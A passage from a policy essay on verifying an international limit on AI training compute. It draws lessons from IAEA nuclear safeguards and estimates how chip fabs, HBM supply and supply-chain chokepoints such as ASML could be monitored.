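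Huawei was still using the dies a year after TSMC cut off the supply. Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reports that TechInsights took apart several 910Cs and found TSMC dies in them, along with an older type of HBM. Cao's *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Investigation* (2025), summarising the Reuters report, states that TSMC might have to pay $1 billion or more to settle the American investigation, but nobody could say when or how it would end.

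This would count as reported output in the classification above, although CSIS and others call it a diversion, which it was in ordinary language. TSMC was a known manufacturer, it sold the dies to a paying customer, and nothing suggests its own production figures were wrong. It was mistaken about who the customer was and what the dies were for. An inspector could have checked every wafer against TSMC's books and found nothing missing, which is why the United States responded by making chip manufacturers check their customers more carefully.

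MIRI's plan to track each chip until it reaches a declared data centre would have had a better chance of exposing the scheme, because 2 million dies would have left the factory without reaching one. But the tracking would have to start with the die. TSMC sold the dies to Sophgo and somebody else packaged them, so a register of finished accelerators would never have included them.

### Correct and complete declarations

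Governments have more than fifty years of experience with a similar problem in nuclear arms control. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to make any. They also agree to report their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and to let its inspectors check the reports. Richard Hooper, who managed a major reform of these inspections, explains in an article for the IAEA (2003) that inspectors check whether a state's declaration is correct, meaning that everything in it is true, and complete, meaning that it leaves nothing out.

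For chips, checking whether declarations are correct could expose diversion and disguised production, but only checking whether they are complete can find an undeclared fab. Neither check would address a fab in a non-member state.

Until the early 1990s the IAEA was good at checking that states' declarations were correct but did little to check that they were complete. Its inspectors assumed that a state's first report listed everything, then went from site to site measuring material, checking seals and reviewing camera footage. According to Baker's history, no state is known to have tried to remove enough material for a bomb from a site under these inspections. Over the same period, however, Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria built secret nuclear facilities that the inspections failed to reveal. The inspections may well have deterred diversion from declared sites, but governments that wanted a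 bomb built undeclared facilities instead.

Iraq had belonged to the treaty since 1969. Thorne (1992), in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*, recalls that IAEA inspectors went twice a year to the Tuwaitha research centre, where the areas Iraq had declared took up little more than a quarter of the site. After Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council ordered it to declare everything related to nuclear weapons and sent the IAEA to inspect. With help from Iraqi staff, the first team quickly located most of the declared fuel, which Iraq had reported correctly.

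The same team visited a site called Tarmiya, which Iraq described as a transformer factory. Its enormous electricity supply and many identical electrical cabinets didn't fit that description. Veterans of the American wartime bomb project studied photographs of the buildings, and intelligence agencies supplied information about a programme to enrich uranium with calutrons, which use huge magnets to separate its isotopes.

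A second team searched for the magnets. Iraqi officials kept it out of a military camp for three days, and by then the equipment was gone. When the inspectors arrived unannounced at another camp, two of them climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by a back exit. Their colleagues chased it by car and photographed nearly a hundred heavy vehicles loaded with equipment. Within weeks Iraq admitted to several enrichment programmes and to almost 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported.

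Baker notes that some of the secret work took place in buildings next to the ones that inspectors visited. The SMIC wafer bridge would create the same weakness for chip inspectors. Uncovering the programme also took a lost war, a Security Council resolution and foreign intelligence, none of which an inspectorate for chip factories could count on.

The IAEA responded with a reform that led in 1997 to the Additional Protocol, a voluntary supplementary agreement. States that accept it must report much more, including uranium mines, research on the fuel cycle, and the manufacture of sensitive equipment such as centrifuges. Inspectors can enter any building on a nuclear site at short notice. With some restrictions, they can also take samples elsewhere in the country, for example by wiping surfaces for traces of nuclear material. Analysts then compare the state's declarations with trade records,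 satellite images and scientific publications to judge whether its nuclear programme makes sense as a whole. If they conclude that a state has no secret sites, the IAEA can inspect some of its declared material less often, because the state would have nowhere to secretly process any material it diverted.

For chip factories, this would mean looking at equipment makers, research laboratories and neighbouring buildings as well as the fabs, and having the right to visit undeclared sites.

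The Additional Protocol took years to spread, though, and only 32 were in force by April 2003. By 2021, 132 were in force, but the IAEA was still working out whether 60 of those states had undeclared material or activities. Baker adds that inspectors depend heavily on tips from national intelligence agencies to know where to look. The protocol has no known major failure, but it has had few tests. The one clear test is Iran, where samples from three suspected sites contained man-made uranium particles that the government struggled to explain.

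Cooperation also matters. Hooper contrasts South Africa, which helped inspectors through a long and successful review of its past programme, with North Korea, which stopped cooperating once inspectors found discrepancies.

### Where chips differ from uranium

The nuclear comparison fits disguised production well. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can rearrange its centrifuges to produce material for bombs, much as a phone-chip fab can switch to accelerators. The comparison fits less well when the task is to find out what a building was used for in the past. Uranium and plutonium are rare and radioactive, and processing them leaves distinctive particles. Baker sees no obvious equivalent for AI. Swabbing a fab's walls is unlikely to show whether it made phone processors or accelerators.

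Chip inspectors would have one large advantage over nuclear inspectors. As Baker notes, the supply chain for high-end chips is much more concentrated than the one for nuclear material, and a state would find it hard to copy in secret. But the designers of the original nuclear inspections reasoned similarly. They assumed that most countries would find it too difficult to build their own complete nuclear fuel cycle, and that intelligence agencies would notice and report any that tried. The first assumption eventually stopped being true, and the second failed in Iraq.

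Iraq also chose calutrons, which many experts considered obsolete. The United States had abandoned them decades earlier for a better process, and Thorne warns against ignoring old technology when a government doesn't care about cost. The same warning applies to a state that makes accelerators without EUV machines, since it wouldn't need to sell the chips at a profit.

Nuclear inspectors also have a rough idea of how much missing material matters. The IAEA uses 8 kg of plutonium as the amount needed for one bomb, although critics say a bomb could take only 1 to 4 kg. No government or international body has set a comparable figure for accelerators, and any figure would have to fall as training methods improved.

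## How much unmonitored production would matter

No count of accelerators will balance exactly, because chips break and clerks make mistakes. Inspectors would need to know how many missing accelerators should alarm them and how soon they would have to detect the loss. The IAEA has set both numbers for plutonium and uranium. The same method works for chips, but the numbers depend heavily on what the agreement is meant to prevent.

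### The nuclear model

The IAEA uses a unit called the significant quantity, which its glossary defines as roughly the amount of nuclear material from which inspectors can't rule out that a state could make a nuclear explosive. It is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium. For uranium enriched below 20 percent, it is 75 kg of uranium-235, because that uranium needs more processing before it can be used in a bomb. All three figures include an allowance for material lost while making the bomb.

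The deadline comes from the conversion time, the time a state would need to turn the material into finished metal parts for a weapon. The IAEA estimates 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal, one to three months for plutonium in used reactor fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. These estimates assume that the state has already built and tested everything else it needs. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the agency's rule that inspectors should detect a loss in about the same time. The rule allows longer where the IAEA has concluded that a state has no undeclared material.

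The IAEA's thresholds are partly a matter of budget. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, notes that the IAEA uses 8 kg for plutonium, while the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg because it makes different assumptions about the adversary. If the IAEA adopted 4 kg, its inspectors would have to visit about twice as often, and the agency is chronically short of money. Keeping 8 kg leaves a risk that a state could build a weapon from an amount the inspections aren't designed to detect.

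For AI, Koopmanschap and Barten start from a compute threshold, the quantity of computing above which a violation becomes possible. They leave its height open. Once an agreement sets one, the number of chips follows:

chips needed = operations in the forbidden run / (operations per chip per second × seconds available)

### A strict test: MIRI's thresholds

MIRI's draft treaty gives the first figure to put into the formula. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (floating-point operations, the individual arithmetic steps in training) and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The draft also limits unmonitored clusters to 16 H100s, or about $500,000 of hardware in 2025. Scher and colleagues chose this limit so that an illegal run on such a cluster would be impractically slow.

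An H100 can do at most 989 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic and twice as many in less precise 8-bit arithmetic. If a cheat trained in 8-bit at half the maximum speed, 16 H100s would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, and 1,000 would need about 12 days. In 16-bit arithmetic, at the 40 percent utilisation that Scher and Thiergart treat as typical of training, 16 H100s would need five years and 1,000 would need 29 days.

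The cluster limit does much less to protect the draft's lower thresholds. On the faster assumption, 16 H100s pass 10²² FLOP in about a week. In about ten weeks they pass 10²³, the draft's ceiling for further training of models that existed before the agreement. An owner could therefore break both rules without having enough chips to trigger an inspection. *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own*, from the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests a limit of about eight H100s, on the grounds that too low a limit spoils some interesting projects and too high a limit could kill everyone. Eight H100s would take twice as long, but they would still pass 10²² FLOP in about two weeks.

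One thousand H100-equivalents is a reasonable significant quantity under the 10²⁴ ban, since a cheat could finish the banned run on them in less than a month. The deadline for detecting missing chips would depend on where in the supply chain they were taken, as it does for plutonium. Working accelerators could finish the run in 12 days if a data centre was ready. Finished wafers would take about 10 weeks to become working accelerators, and blank wafers 24 to 30 weeks. A monthly check would therefore be frequent enough at a fab, but not for finished accelerators in a warehouse. The draft requires register updates only every 90 days, so a cheat who removed 130 H100s the day after an update could complete the banned run before the next one.

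A figure of 1,000 is impractical because nobody could count that accurately. AI Futures Project's *Compute Forecast*, from April 2025, projected 100 million H100-equivalents worldwide by December 2027, and 1,000 is one part in 100,000 of that. Another thousand chips from a hidden fab would make little difference until governments had found most of the roughly one million existing chips that tracing is likely to miss.

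Estimates of computing power depend on how chip speed is measured. MIRI's draft defines an H100-equivalent by 16-bit speed, while Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* uses the 8-bit speed on a chip's specification sheet, so a chip can count as more H100-equivalents under one definition than under the other. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that without exports or smuggling, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much AI computing power from chips made in 2026 as China would. The range reflects whether one rates Nvidia's Blackwell chips by their 4-bit or 8-bit speed.

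### A looser test: the frontier

Many existing models exceed MIRI's threshold. By the estimates Scher and colleagues use, training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. Neither was the most capable model of 2025. GPT-4, from 2023, took roughly 2 × 10²⁵. According to Epoch AI, xAI's Grok-3 was the first model above 10²⁶, in February 2025.

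Companies seldom publish how much compute they used to train their newest models. A frontier run in late 2026 might take 10²⁷ FLOP, though this guess could be several times too high or too low. At that size, 1,000 H100s would take 32 years to finish the run, and a cheat who wanted to finish in six months would need about 64,000. On this test the significant quantity is 64 times as large, and inspectors have months to find the chips after training starts.

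There is a good case for the looser test. Models trained with far more than 10²⁴ FLOP already exist, and some are free to download. If a pause began tomorrow, a secret run at 10²⁴ FLOP using today's methods would produce a worse model than the cheater could get legally.

Scher and colleagues reply that nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous, and that algorithms keep improving. If the compute needed for a given result fell by a factor of three each year, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP could match today's 10²⁷ FLOP run in a little over six years. The strict threshold is therefore meant for the later years of a long pause. For the first year or two, the looser threshold seems closer to the scale that would be dangerous, unless a cheater has found a much better algorithm and kept it secret.

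### From wafers to accelerators

The output of a fab, with the packaging plant behind it, is

accelerators per month = wafer starts × dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield

up to the number that the available HBM can equip. If an accelerator contains two processor dies, as Huawei's Ascend 910C does, the result has to be halved.

Dies per wafer depends on the area of the die. For a wafer of diameter d and a die of area A, a standard approximation is

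dies per wafer = πd² / 4A − πd / √(2A)

where the second term removes the incomplete dies around the edge. The H100's die measures 814 mm². On a 300 mm wafer the first term gives about 87 and the second about 23, which leaves 63 candidates. If half of them work, 32 wafers hold 1,000 working dies. A fab starting 1,000 wafers a month would make about 31,500 working dies, and if 95 percent survive packaging, about 30,000 accelerators. Both yields are assumptions. A large commercial fab starts tens of thousands of wafers a month, so 1,000 is a small corner of one.

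A fab without EUV machines would do much worse. A 7 nm die of the same size might be worth about 0.4 H100-equivalents, which lies between the values implied by two comparisons. Nvidia's 7 nm A100 has about a third of the H100's 16-bit speed. A report by the US House Select Committee on the CCP treats the two-die 910C as comparable to an H100, which would make each die worth about half an H100.

Yield is harder to estimate. The Longterm Wiki, a secondary source, gives 20 to 50 percent for China's 7 nm production, and no chipmaker has published a figure to check that against. At a 30 percent yield, with 80 percent of good dies surviving packaging, 1,000 wafers would produce about 15,000 packaged dies, or 6,000 H100-equivalents. The wiki's full range gives 4,000 to 10,000. The older process therefore gives about a fifth of the computing power per wafer, mostly because each chip is slower.

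For comparison with these assumptions, the House committee puts Huawei's actual output at no more than about 200,000 AI chips in 2025. If all of those were 910Cs and SMIC had made every die, SMIC would have needed about 2,200 wafer starts a month. The real number was probably lower, since Huawei still had dies from TSMC.

### When memory sets the limit

Each H100 uses five working stacks of HBM, so 31,500 dies a month require about 157,500 stacks. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) identified memory and packaging, rather than wafer supply, as the limits on accelerator production.

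The shortage could be far worse for a covert producer, because only a few companies make HBM and inspectors would be watching them. Suppose the 7 nm fab needs four stacks for each die and can get only 20,000 stacks a month, enough for 5,000 dies. After packaging losses, it would produce about 1,600 H100-equivalents a month instead of 6,000, about as many as a fab a quarter of its size.

Once the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits production, extra wafers don't yield more accelerators, and inspectors would learn more from the HBM supply than from the size of the fab. How tight the limit is for China depends on how quickly its own memory makers expand. A state could also stockpile HBM before an agreement began, or put fewer stacks on each accelerator and accept slower training. It could even do without HBM, as makers of gaming cards do.

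### Gaming cards, phones and laptops

Gaming graphics cards have the same matrix circuits as AI accelerators, but they use cheaper memory and need no advanced packaging. *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, published by the policy institute IAPS before GPT-5 came out, studied whether China could train large models on such cards. IAPS interviewed specialists in distributed computing and simulated three stockpiling campaigns up to 2035. It estimated that data-centre GPUs would train large models about three times as fast as gaming cards in 2025, and about five times as fast by 2035. Gaming cards cost less than a tenth as much. Driver software, warranties and fitting the cards into servers would cause problems, but IAPS thought good engineers could manage them, and Chinese workshops were already refitting cards with more memory.

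IAPS concluded that a well-funded buyer could collect hundreds of thousands of cards, perhaps millions, over ten years. That would be enough to reproduce GPT-4 quickly, though not to keep up with the frontier.

At three gaming cards per H100, the 1,000-chip quantity becomes 3,000 cards. A fab could make them without HBM. If their dies were as large as the H100's and half of them worked, each wafer would supply about 10 H100-equivalents for large training runs, more than the 7 nm fab gets per wafer with unlimited HBM. Inspectors following a rule to look for HBM would miss this production.

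MIRI's draft deals with repurposed hardware where it is used, by counting it towards the cluster limit. The limit applies to memory as well as speed, and is set at the level of 16 H100s, which have 1,280 GB, so a room with 41 gaming cards of 32 GB each would exceed it. Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer GPUs to later research. These could be included with a higher number and a longer deadline than for accelerators, much as the IAEA sets a larger quantity for low-enriched uranium than for highly enriched uranium.

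Phones and laptops are a much weaker substitute. In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander reports *Plan A*'s estimate that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers. The estimate assumes today's devices and a cheat who has solved the technical problems of linking them. Those problems are severe because the devices have little memory and exchange data slowly. Alexander argues that even the Chinese government couldn't enlist so many devices in secret. He is surely right, since it would need 400 to 800 million of them if the world has about 8 billion.

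The estimate is much less comforting under MIRI's threshold. If a frontier run takes 10²⁷ FLOP, a run at 10²⁴ is a thousandth of the size and, if the number of devices scales in proportion, would take 400,000 to 800,000 of them. A government or a large company could own that many. Alexander also mentions that the largest decentralised training run so far reached about the same fraction of frontier scale, 0.1 percent. That run used AI chips in different places, and nobody has shown that phones could do the same.

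*Plan A* allows for growth in consumer hardware. If production were on course to reach about twice its present level, which Alexander expects in the mid-2030s at current rates, governments would cap it or have the chips redesigned so that they couldn't train AI. But making training twice as efficient has the same effect as doubling the hardware, and if efficiency triples each year, it doubles in less than eight months. Monitoring phone sales would therefore give little warning. The limit on consumer devices would work only if governments also slowed research on algorithms.

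### How small a fab would matter

The table shows how many wafers a fab would need to start each month to produce each quantity in a year, if it had all the HBM it could use. The quantity in the last row is the size of the hidden project in *Plan A*, about 500,000 H100-equivalents.

| What the chips are for | H100-equivalents | Wafer starts a month, H100-class process | Wafer starts a month, 7 nm without EUV |
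|---|---|---|---|
| A 10²⁴ FLOP run in 12 days | 1,000 | 3 | 14 |
| A 10²⁷ FLOP run in six months | 64,000 | 180 | 900 |
| *Plan A*'s hidden project | 500,000 | 1,400 | 7,000 |

Nearly all of these fabs would be tiny by commercial standards. In a large declared fab, 900 wafers a month might be only a few percent of production, and the owner could try to pass them off as ordinary losses.

A separate hidden fab could hardly be small enough to ignore, because it needs at least one of every machine in the process, however few wafers it starts. If its single DUV scanner exposes 200 wafers an hour and runs 70 percent of the time, it can make about 100,000 exposures a month. At 80 exposures per 7 nm wafer, that would support about 1,250 wafers a month. With enough of the other machines to keep up, the fab could produce enough chips for a frontier training run within a year. Inspectors could not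 safely exempt a research or pilot line with a working 7 nm process because of its size.

Scarce memory affects this more than poor yield does. With 20,000 HBM stacks a month, the 7 nm fab would take 40 months to get enough memory for 64,000 H100-equivalents, however many wafers it started. By comparison, raising its die yield from 20 to 50 percent would cut the required fab size by a factor of 2.5.

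How much unmonitored production matters depends far more on which runs are forbidden than on any property of the fab. For a six-month run, 64 H100s are a significant quantity if the ban is set at 10²⁴ FLOP, compared with 64,000 if it is set at 10²⁷.

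## Why the supply chain is concentrated, and what that allows

Even a tiny fab could supply a forbidden training run, so inspectors couldn't count on a fab's size to reveal it. They might do better to watch what every such fab has to buy. At several steps in making accelerators, one to three companies supply most of the world, and proposals to govern production usually start from that concentration.

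A large market share doesn't make a step easy to govern, though. A company may hold 90 percent of a market because it is slightly cheaper than rivals who could replace it within a year. For an agreement, a step is a chokepoint if it passes five tests:

1. Few suppliers: a handful of companies make the product, and governments know who they are.
2. No substitute: a fab can't make accelerators without the product.
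3. Slow replication: a new supplier would need many years to make something equivalent.
4. Traceable units: inspectors can follow each item from the supplier to the user.
5. Continued dependence: the buyer still needs parts, upgrades or engineers from the supplier after delivery.

Market share shows only whether a product has few suppliers. If it also has no substitute and is slow to replicate, governments can block a fab by refusing a sale. If units are traceable, inspectors could use them to locate fabs. If buyers still depend on the supplier after the sale, governments would keep some control over products they have already allowed to be sold. The table gives a rough judgement of each step in the supply chain as of late 2026, excluding China's own suppliers.

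| Step | Main suppliers | Substitute | Replication | Traceable? | Needs the supplier afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | ASML | DUV machines, with much lower output | Took about 30 years the first time | Yes | Yes |
| Advanced DUV machines | ASML, Nikon | None at 7 nm | Many years | Mostly | Yes |
| Other fab equipment | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA, Tokyo Electron | Rival tools for some steps | Varies by tool | Poorly | Yes, but fabs can cope for years |
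| Leading-edge fabs | TSMC, Samsung, Intel | Older nodes | Three to five years, with a developed process | The fab is, its dies aren't | No |
| HBM | SK hynix, Samsung, Micron | Older HBM or graphics memory | Years | Poorly | No |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, Intel | Simpler packages, without HBM | Two to three years | Poorly | No |
| Chip design | Nvidia, Google and others | Many | A year or longer | No | Little |

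### EUV machines

ASML is still the only company that makes EUV machines. It sold 44 in 2024 and 48 in 2025, including four of the newer high-NA type in 2025, according to *Financial performance*, part of its annual report. Demand for AI chips has since pushed the numbers up. In July 2026, ASML (2026) put its capacity for that year at around 65 standard EUV machines. It planned to increase capacity by 30 percent for 2027, to about 85 machines, and was looking into another 30 percent for 2028, to about 110. Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026) reports that by October ASML expected to fall short of demand in both years, and some customers were asking about orders for 2029 and 2030.

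The total number installed is less certain. Adding up ASML's yearly sales since 2018 gives about 300 machines by the end of 2025, and deliveries in 2026 should take the total past 360. This count leaves out a few early machines and does not subtract any that owners have retired. TSMC has the largest share. In 2020, it estimated that it had about half of all active EUV machines (Cutress, *TSMC*, 2020). An analyst quoted in LaPedus, *ASML posts results; Intel Puts High NA EUV Into Production*, thinks TSMC could get 38 of the 88 machines that ASML will supply in 2027, though it wants about 45.

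A monitoring body could keep a list of a few hundred machines, with an address for each. ASML knows its buyers, and the machines are hard to move because they are delicate and weigh 180 tonnes each. Inspectors could also check ASML's figures against those of its most important supplier, the German company Carl Zeiss SMT. Zeiss is the only source of ASML's lenses, mirrors and other critical optics, according to ASML's *Strategic report*, and Zeiss's capacity limits how many machines ASML can build. If Zeiss delivered optics for 70 machines and ASML reported 65, inspectors would ask ASML to account for the other five sets.

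The list would have to be almost perfect, because losing track of one EUV machine in 360 would be serious. ASML's current standard model exposes up to 230 wafers an hour. Running at that speed 70 percent of the time, it would make about 117,000 exposures a month. If each wafer needs 15 EUV exposures, which is an assumption, one machine could handle the EUV steps for nearly 8,000 wafers a month, more than five times what *Plan A*'s hidden project would need on an H100-class process. The fab would still need every other kind of machine and a great deal of HBM.

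Counting machines would not be enough to measure capacity, because their output differs. The previous model processed 160 wafers an hour, and ASML sells upgrades that raise the output of machines already in use. An inspector's list would have to include each machine's version as well as its location.

Upgrades and servicing brought ASML €8.2 billion in 2025, a quarter of its sales. An owner of its machines who lost ASML's support would lose the upgrades at once and would find repairs increasingly difficult, since many EUV parts come from a single supplier. The dependence isn't absolute, as ASML lists among its business risks that customers may do more of the servicing themselves or find another company to do it.

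ASML also makes the next generation of machines, called high-NA, so the move to them won't weaken its position. Intel already uses high-NA machines for some layers of a processor that it sells in volume, according to ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026). Samsung and TSMC plan to adopt them over the next several years, as Ars Technica's *Top chipmakers embrace ASML’s $400M machines, agree to crucial chipmaking change* (2026) reports.

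Of the concentrated inputs, EUV machines are the easiest to replace. A fab can make 7 nm accelerators with DUV machines and extra patterning, though each wafer would provide perhaps a fifth of the computing power of one made with EUV. That loss would be too great for a company competing with TSMC, but a government that wanted 64,000 H100-equivalents for one training run could accept it.

### The rest of the fab

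DUV machines therefore matter almost as much as EUV machines for an agreement, and they are harder to track. ASML expects to have the capacity to make about 130 immersion machines, the most capable DUV type, in 2026, twice its expected EUV capacity. The Japanese companies Nikon and Canon also make DUV machines. Many DUV machines are already in the places where locating them would matter most to an agreement. According to McGuire (2025), in *Protecting the Foundation*, Chinese buyers took 90 of ASML's immersion machines in 2024 alone, about 70 percent of that year's total.

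McGuire, a former American official who wants stricter export controls, told Congress that five companies hold 80 to 85 percent of the world market for fab equipment. They are ASML, the American companies Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, and Japan's Tokyo Electron. He says the five are even stronger in advanced equipment, with 100 percent of the market for inspection and measurement tools and for advanced tools to make photomasks. That can't be right for those five alone, because VerWey lists Japan's Lasertec among the suppliers of mask inspection for EUV, and Japan's NuFlare and JEOL and Austria's IMS Nanofabrication as suppliers of the machines that write mask patterns. The claim is more believable for American and allied companies as a group, and the group's share is what matters for an agreement, but inspectors would have to deal with more than five companies.

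Etching, deposition and cleaning tools would be much harder to trace than EUV machines. A fab contains many of them, and fabs that make chips for cars and phones buy similar ones. Toolmakers can also often swap one company's components for another's, so if one country blocks sales of a pump or power supply, a competitor elsewhere may be able to supply it.

Some materials would be useful to monitor because fabs use them up and have to keep buying more. VerWey names only two suppliers of blank EUV masks, AGC and Hoya, both Japanese, and most of the EUV photoresist suppliers he lists are also Japanese. A fab that bought far more of these materials than its declared production required would have to explain why. A fab without EUV wouldn't buy them at all.

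### Fabs, memory and packaging

By a common estimate, TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processor chips, but it could be replaced. TSMC, Samsung and Intel all began mass production at 2 nm in late 2025, according to TrendForce's *ASML's High-NA EUV for 2027-28* (2026). Intel says its Fab 52 in Arizona can start more than 10,000 wafers a week on its most advanced process. If Intel used all of those wafers for dies the size of the H100's and half the dies worked, the fab would make well over a million good dies a month. Intel doesn't plan to do this and its yields are still improving, but an agreement that covered only TSMC would leave out a great deal of capacity.

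Leading-edge fabs are easy to find, but their products are hard to track. For example, 2 million of TSMC's dies ended up with Huawei. A die is also finished when it leaves the factory. Whoever has it needs nothing more from TSMC, so a government that regrets the sale can't cut off support afterwards, the way it could with a lithography machine.

Outside China, every HBM stack comes from SK hynix or Samsung plants in South Korea or from Micron's fabs in Taiwan and Japan, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess*. Three companies are few enough to monitor, and inspectors could compare the stacks they ship with the accelerators that packaging plants produce. But a stack is about the size of a fingernail, and inspectors would struggle to track stacks once they reached a trader. Huawei has already used foreign HBM in its accelerators. It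 is therefore best to count HBM as it leaves the memory maker's plant.

Nvidia's accelerators also depend on packaging plants in Taiwan. A Blackwell accelerator has two processor dies, each close to the largest that a lithography machine can print, and eight stacks of HBM. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that all of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity was in Taiwan, so the Blackwell wafers from its Arizona fab travel about 7,000 miles for packaging. The finished accelerators then go to other plants before any come back to an American data centre. Their substrates come mostly from Japan and Taiwan.

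Packaging is a good place to count accelerators today, but a poor chokepoint over the longer term, because an experienced company can build a new plant fairly quickly. Amkor, an American packaging company, broke ground on a $7 billion site in Arizona in October 2025 and expects to start production in early 2028. Intel already does advanced packaging in New Mexico, mostly for its own chips, and Google has reportedly booked Intel to package more than 3 million TPUs in 2028.

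Chip design does worst on the tests, even though Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips. Google and Huawei have also designed successful accelerators, and a design is a file that its owner can copy. Khan (2021) argues in *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* that specialised chip design software is a chokepoint because only American and allied companies supply the best versions. Losing access would slow a company that wanted each new generation of the software, but a state with a working copy could keep using it, and inspectors would have nothing physical to count.

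### Why there are so few suppliers

Khan gives three connected reasons why so few companies can operate profitably at the leading edge: costs keep rising, large producers have lower costs per chip, and skilled workers gather in a few places. ASML spent €4.7 billion on research and development in 2025, which few competitors could afford without similar sales. Some companies have stopped pursuing the leading edge for commercial reasons. In 2018 GlobalFoundries, then the largest contract chipmaker with fabs in the United States, announced that it would stop developing processes beyond 12 nm.

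EUV machines also took decades of work by people in several countries. VerWey traces them to 1981, when American researchers began testing whether low-energy X-rays could form images. In 1986, Hiroo Kinoshita of the Japanese company NTT presented the idea of using these X-rays to make chips, and he later recalled that his audience seemed unwilling to believe he had formed an image. American reviewers rejected a similar proposal from Bell Laboratories, saying that nobody would ever need to print such small features. American national laboratories continued the research, and Intel put $200 million into the technology in 1992. In 2013, ASML shipped the first machine it called ready for production, and the first products containing EUV-made chips went on sale in 2019.

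During those years hundreds of companies learned to make parts that had no other use. ASML still buys about 80 percent of the value of its machines from suppliers. A competitor would have to find or create replacements for many of these suppliers, starting with Zeiss, which works exclusively with ASML.

Much of the knowledge needed to build lithography machines isn't written down. ASML says that engineers with the right skills are scarce and that it usually can't hire them from other industries. It has also had trouble retaining its own knowledge. Nearly all of its PAS 5500 machines, a type introduced in the early 1990s, are still in use. To keep them running until at least 2035, ASML has had to recover old documentation, reverse-engineer components and redesign electronics that nobody makes any more, partly because the engineers who understood them were retiring. An outsider would find this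 harder, but the programme is evidence that reverse engineering can work and that a lithography machine can stay useful for more than thirty years.

Some of these obstacles, namely high costs and the advantages of scale, would deter a company but not a government that didn't care about money. Such a government could run a single fab at a loss indefinitely. It wouldn't need sales like ASML's, which fund €4.7 billion of research a year, and it wouldn't need to build 65 machines a year or match TSMC's yields. A few unreliable machines might be enough, just as Iraq made do with calutrons.

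Tacit knowledge and the supplier network would be much more durable barriers, because a government can't buy them quickly at any price. But a newcomer would have advantages that the pioneers lacked. It would know that EUV lithography works, which Kinoshita's audience did not, and roughly how ASML solved the main problems. It could hire engineers away or steal designs, and ASML reports that thieves have already taken some of its intellectual property. ASML also uses AI to shorten its development work, and a competitor could do the same. A second EUV programme would probably take less than thirty years.

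A state that already has DUV machines can skip most of this for accelerators made with them. Its main problem is keeping the machines running.

### From few suppliers to control

The argument for governing chip production through its suppliers is that anyone who builds an advanced fab has to buy machines from a few companies. The governments of the countries where those companies operate could make them report every delivery, so inspectors would know where the capable fabs are. If an owner refused to let inspectors in, the same governments could cut off spare parts and engineers. A state that wanted to avoid inspection would have to spend many years creating its own suppliers first.

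This argument is strong for new fabs with EUV machines, because it is difficult to see how anyone could equip one secretly while ASML, Zeiss and their governments cooperated with the monitoring body. It is much weaker for fabs that already have their machines, and it doesn't help inspectors determine what a known fab is making. For example, a delivery record would show that a phone-chip fab had ten EUV machines, but not whether it had switched to accelerators.

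Cutting off support also seems to work slowly. Since October 2022 the United States has barred its companies and citizens from servicing equipment at advanced Chinese fabs. Three years later, McGuire reported that the most advanced of them, SMIC South, was still operating, expanding and improving its yields. He attributes this largely to Dutch and Japanese companies, which continued to sell some equipment and kept engineers on site. The American ban therefore shows that fabs full of American tools can run for years without American engineers, at least while other suppliers stay. McGuire thinks China probably couldn't keep its DUV machines running without ASML's help, which may well be true, but nobody has tried withdrawing that help.

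The same episode shows what happens when the governments that control a chokepoint disagree. According to a congressional investigation that McGuire cites, between 2022 and 2024 ASML and Tokyo Electron more than tripled their revenue from Chinese organisations that American companies couldn't supply, while their total revenue from China grew by only half. Under an agreement, every government with an important supplier would have to enforce the same rules, and each would know that its own companies would gain from lax enforcement.

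Nearly all of those governments are on one side of the rivalry that an agreement would have to settle. Khan writes that the United States leads at almost every step of the supply chain together with its partners Japan, the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and Germany. These countries could withhold machines, memory and parts if China cheated, but China would have no comparable product to withhold if the United States did.

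China also has leverage, because it controls much of the world's supply of rare earths, which are used in the magnets in ASML's machines. In 2025 it restricted exports of some rare earths and of foreign products containing them, then suspended the restrictions for a year as part of a trade deal with the United States. ASML had prepared for the restrictions and reported no material effect on its customers. Threatening to cut off magnets would therefore probably be less effective and slower to work than threatening to cut off lithography machines.

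An agreement based on this imbalance might look to China like export controls under another name. China would be accepting limits that its rivals could easily enforce through suppliers, while it would depend on inspectors to learn whether its rivals were complying. China would therefore have good reason to demand access to ASML's delivery records and to plants in the United States, South Korea and Taiwan, and a reason to keep building its own supply chain whatever agreement it signs.

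### Taiwan

More of the important plants are in Taiwan than anywhere else. It has most of TSMC's leading-edge fabs, all of the company's CoWoS packaging and some of Micron's HBM production, and ASML builds parts of its machines there. Few governments recognise Taiwan as a state, and China claims it as part of its territory. ASML refers to Taiwan's "unique international political status" in its list of business risks.

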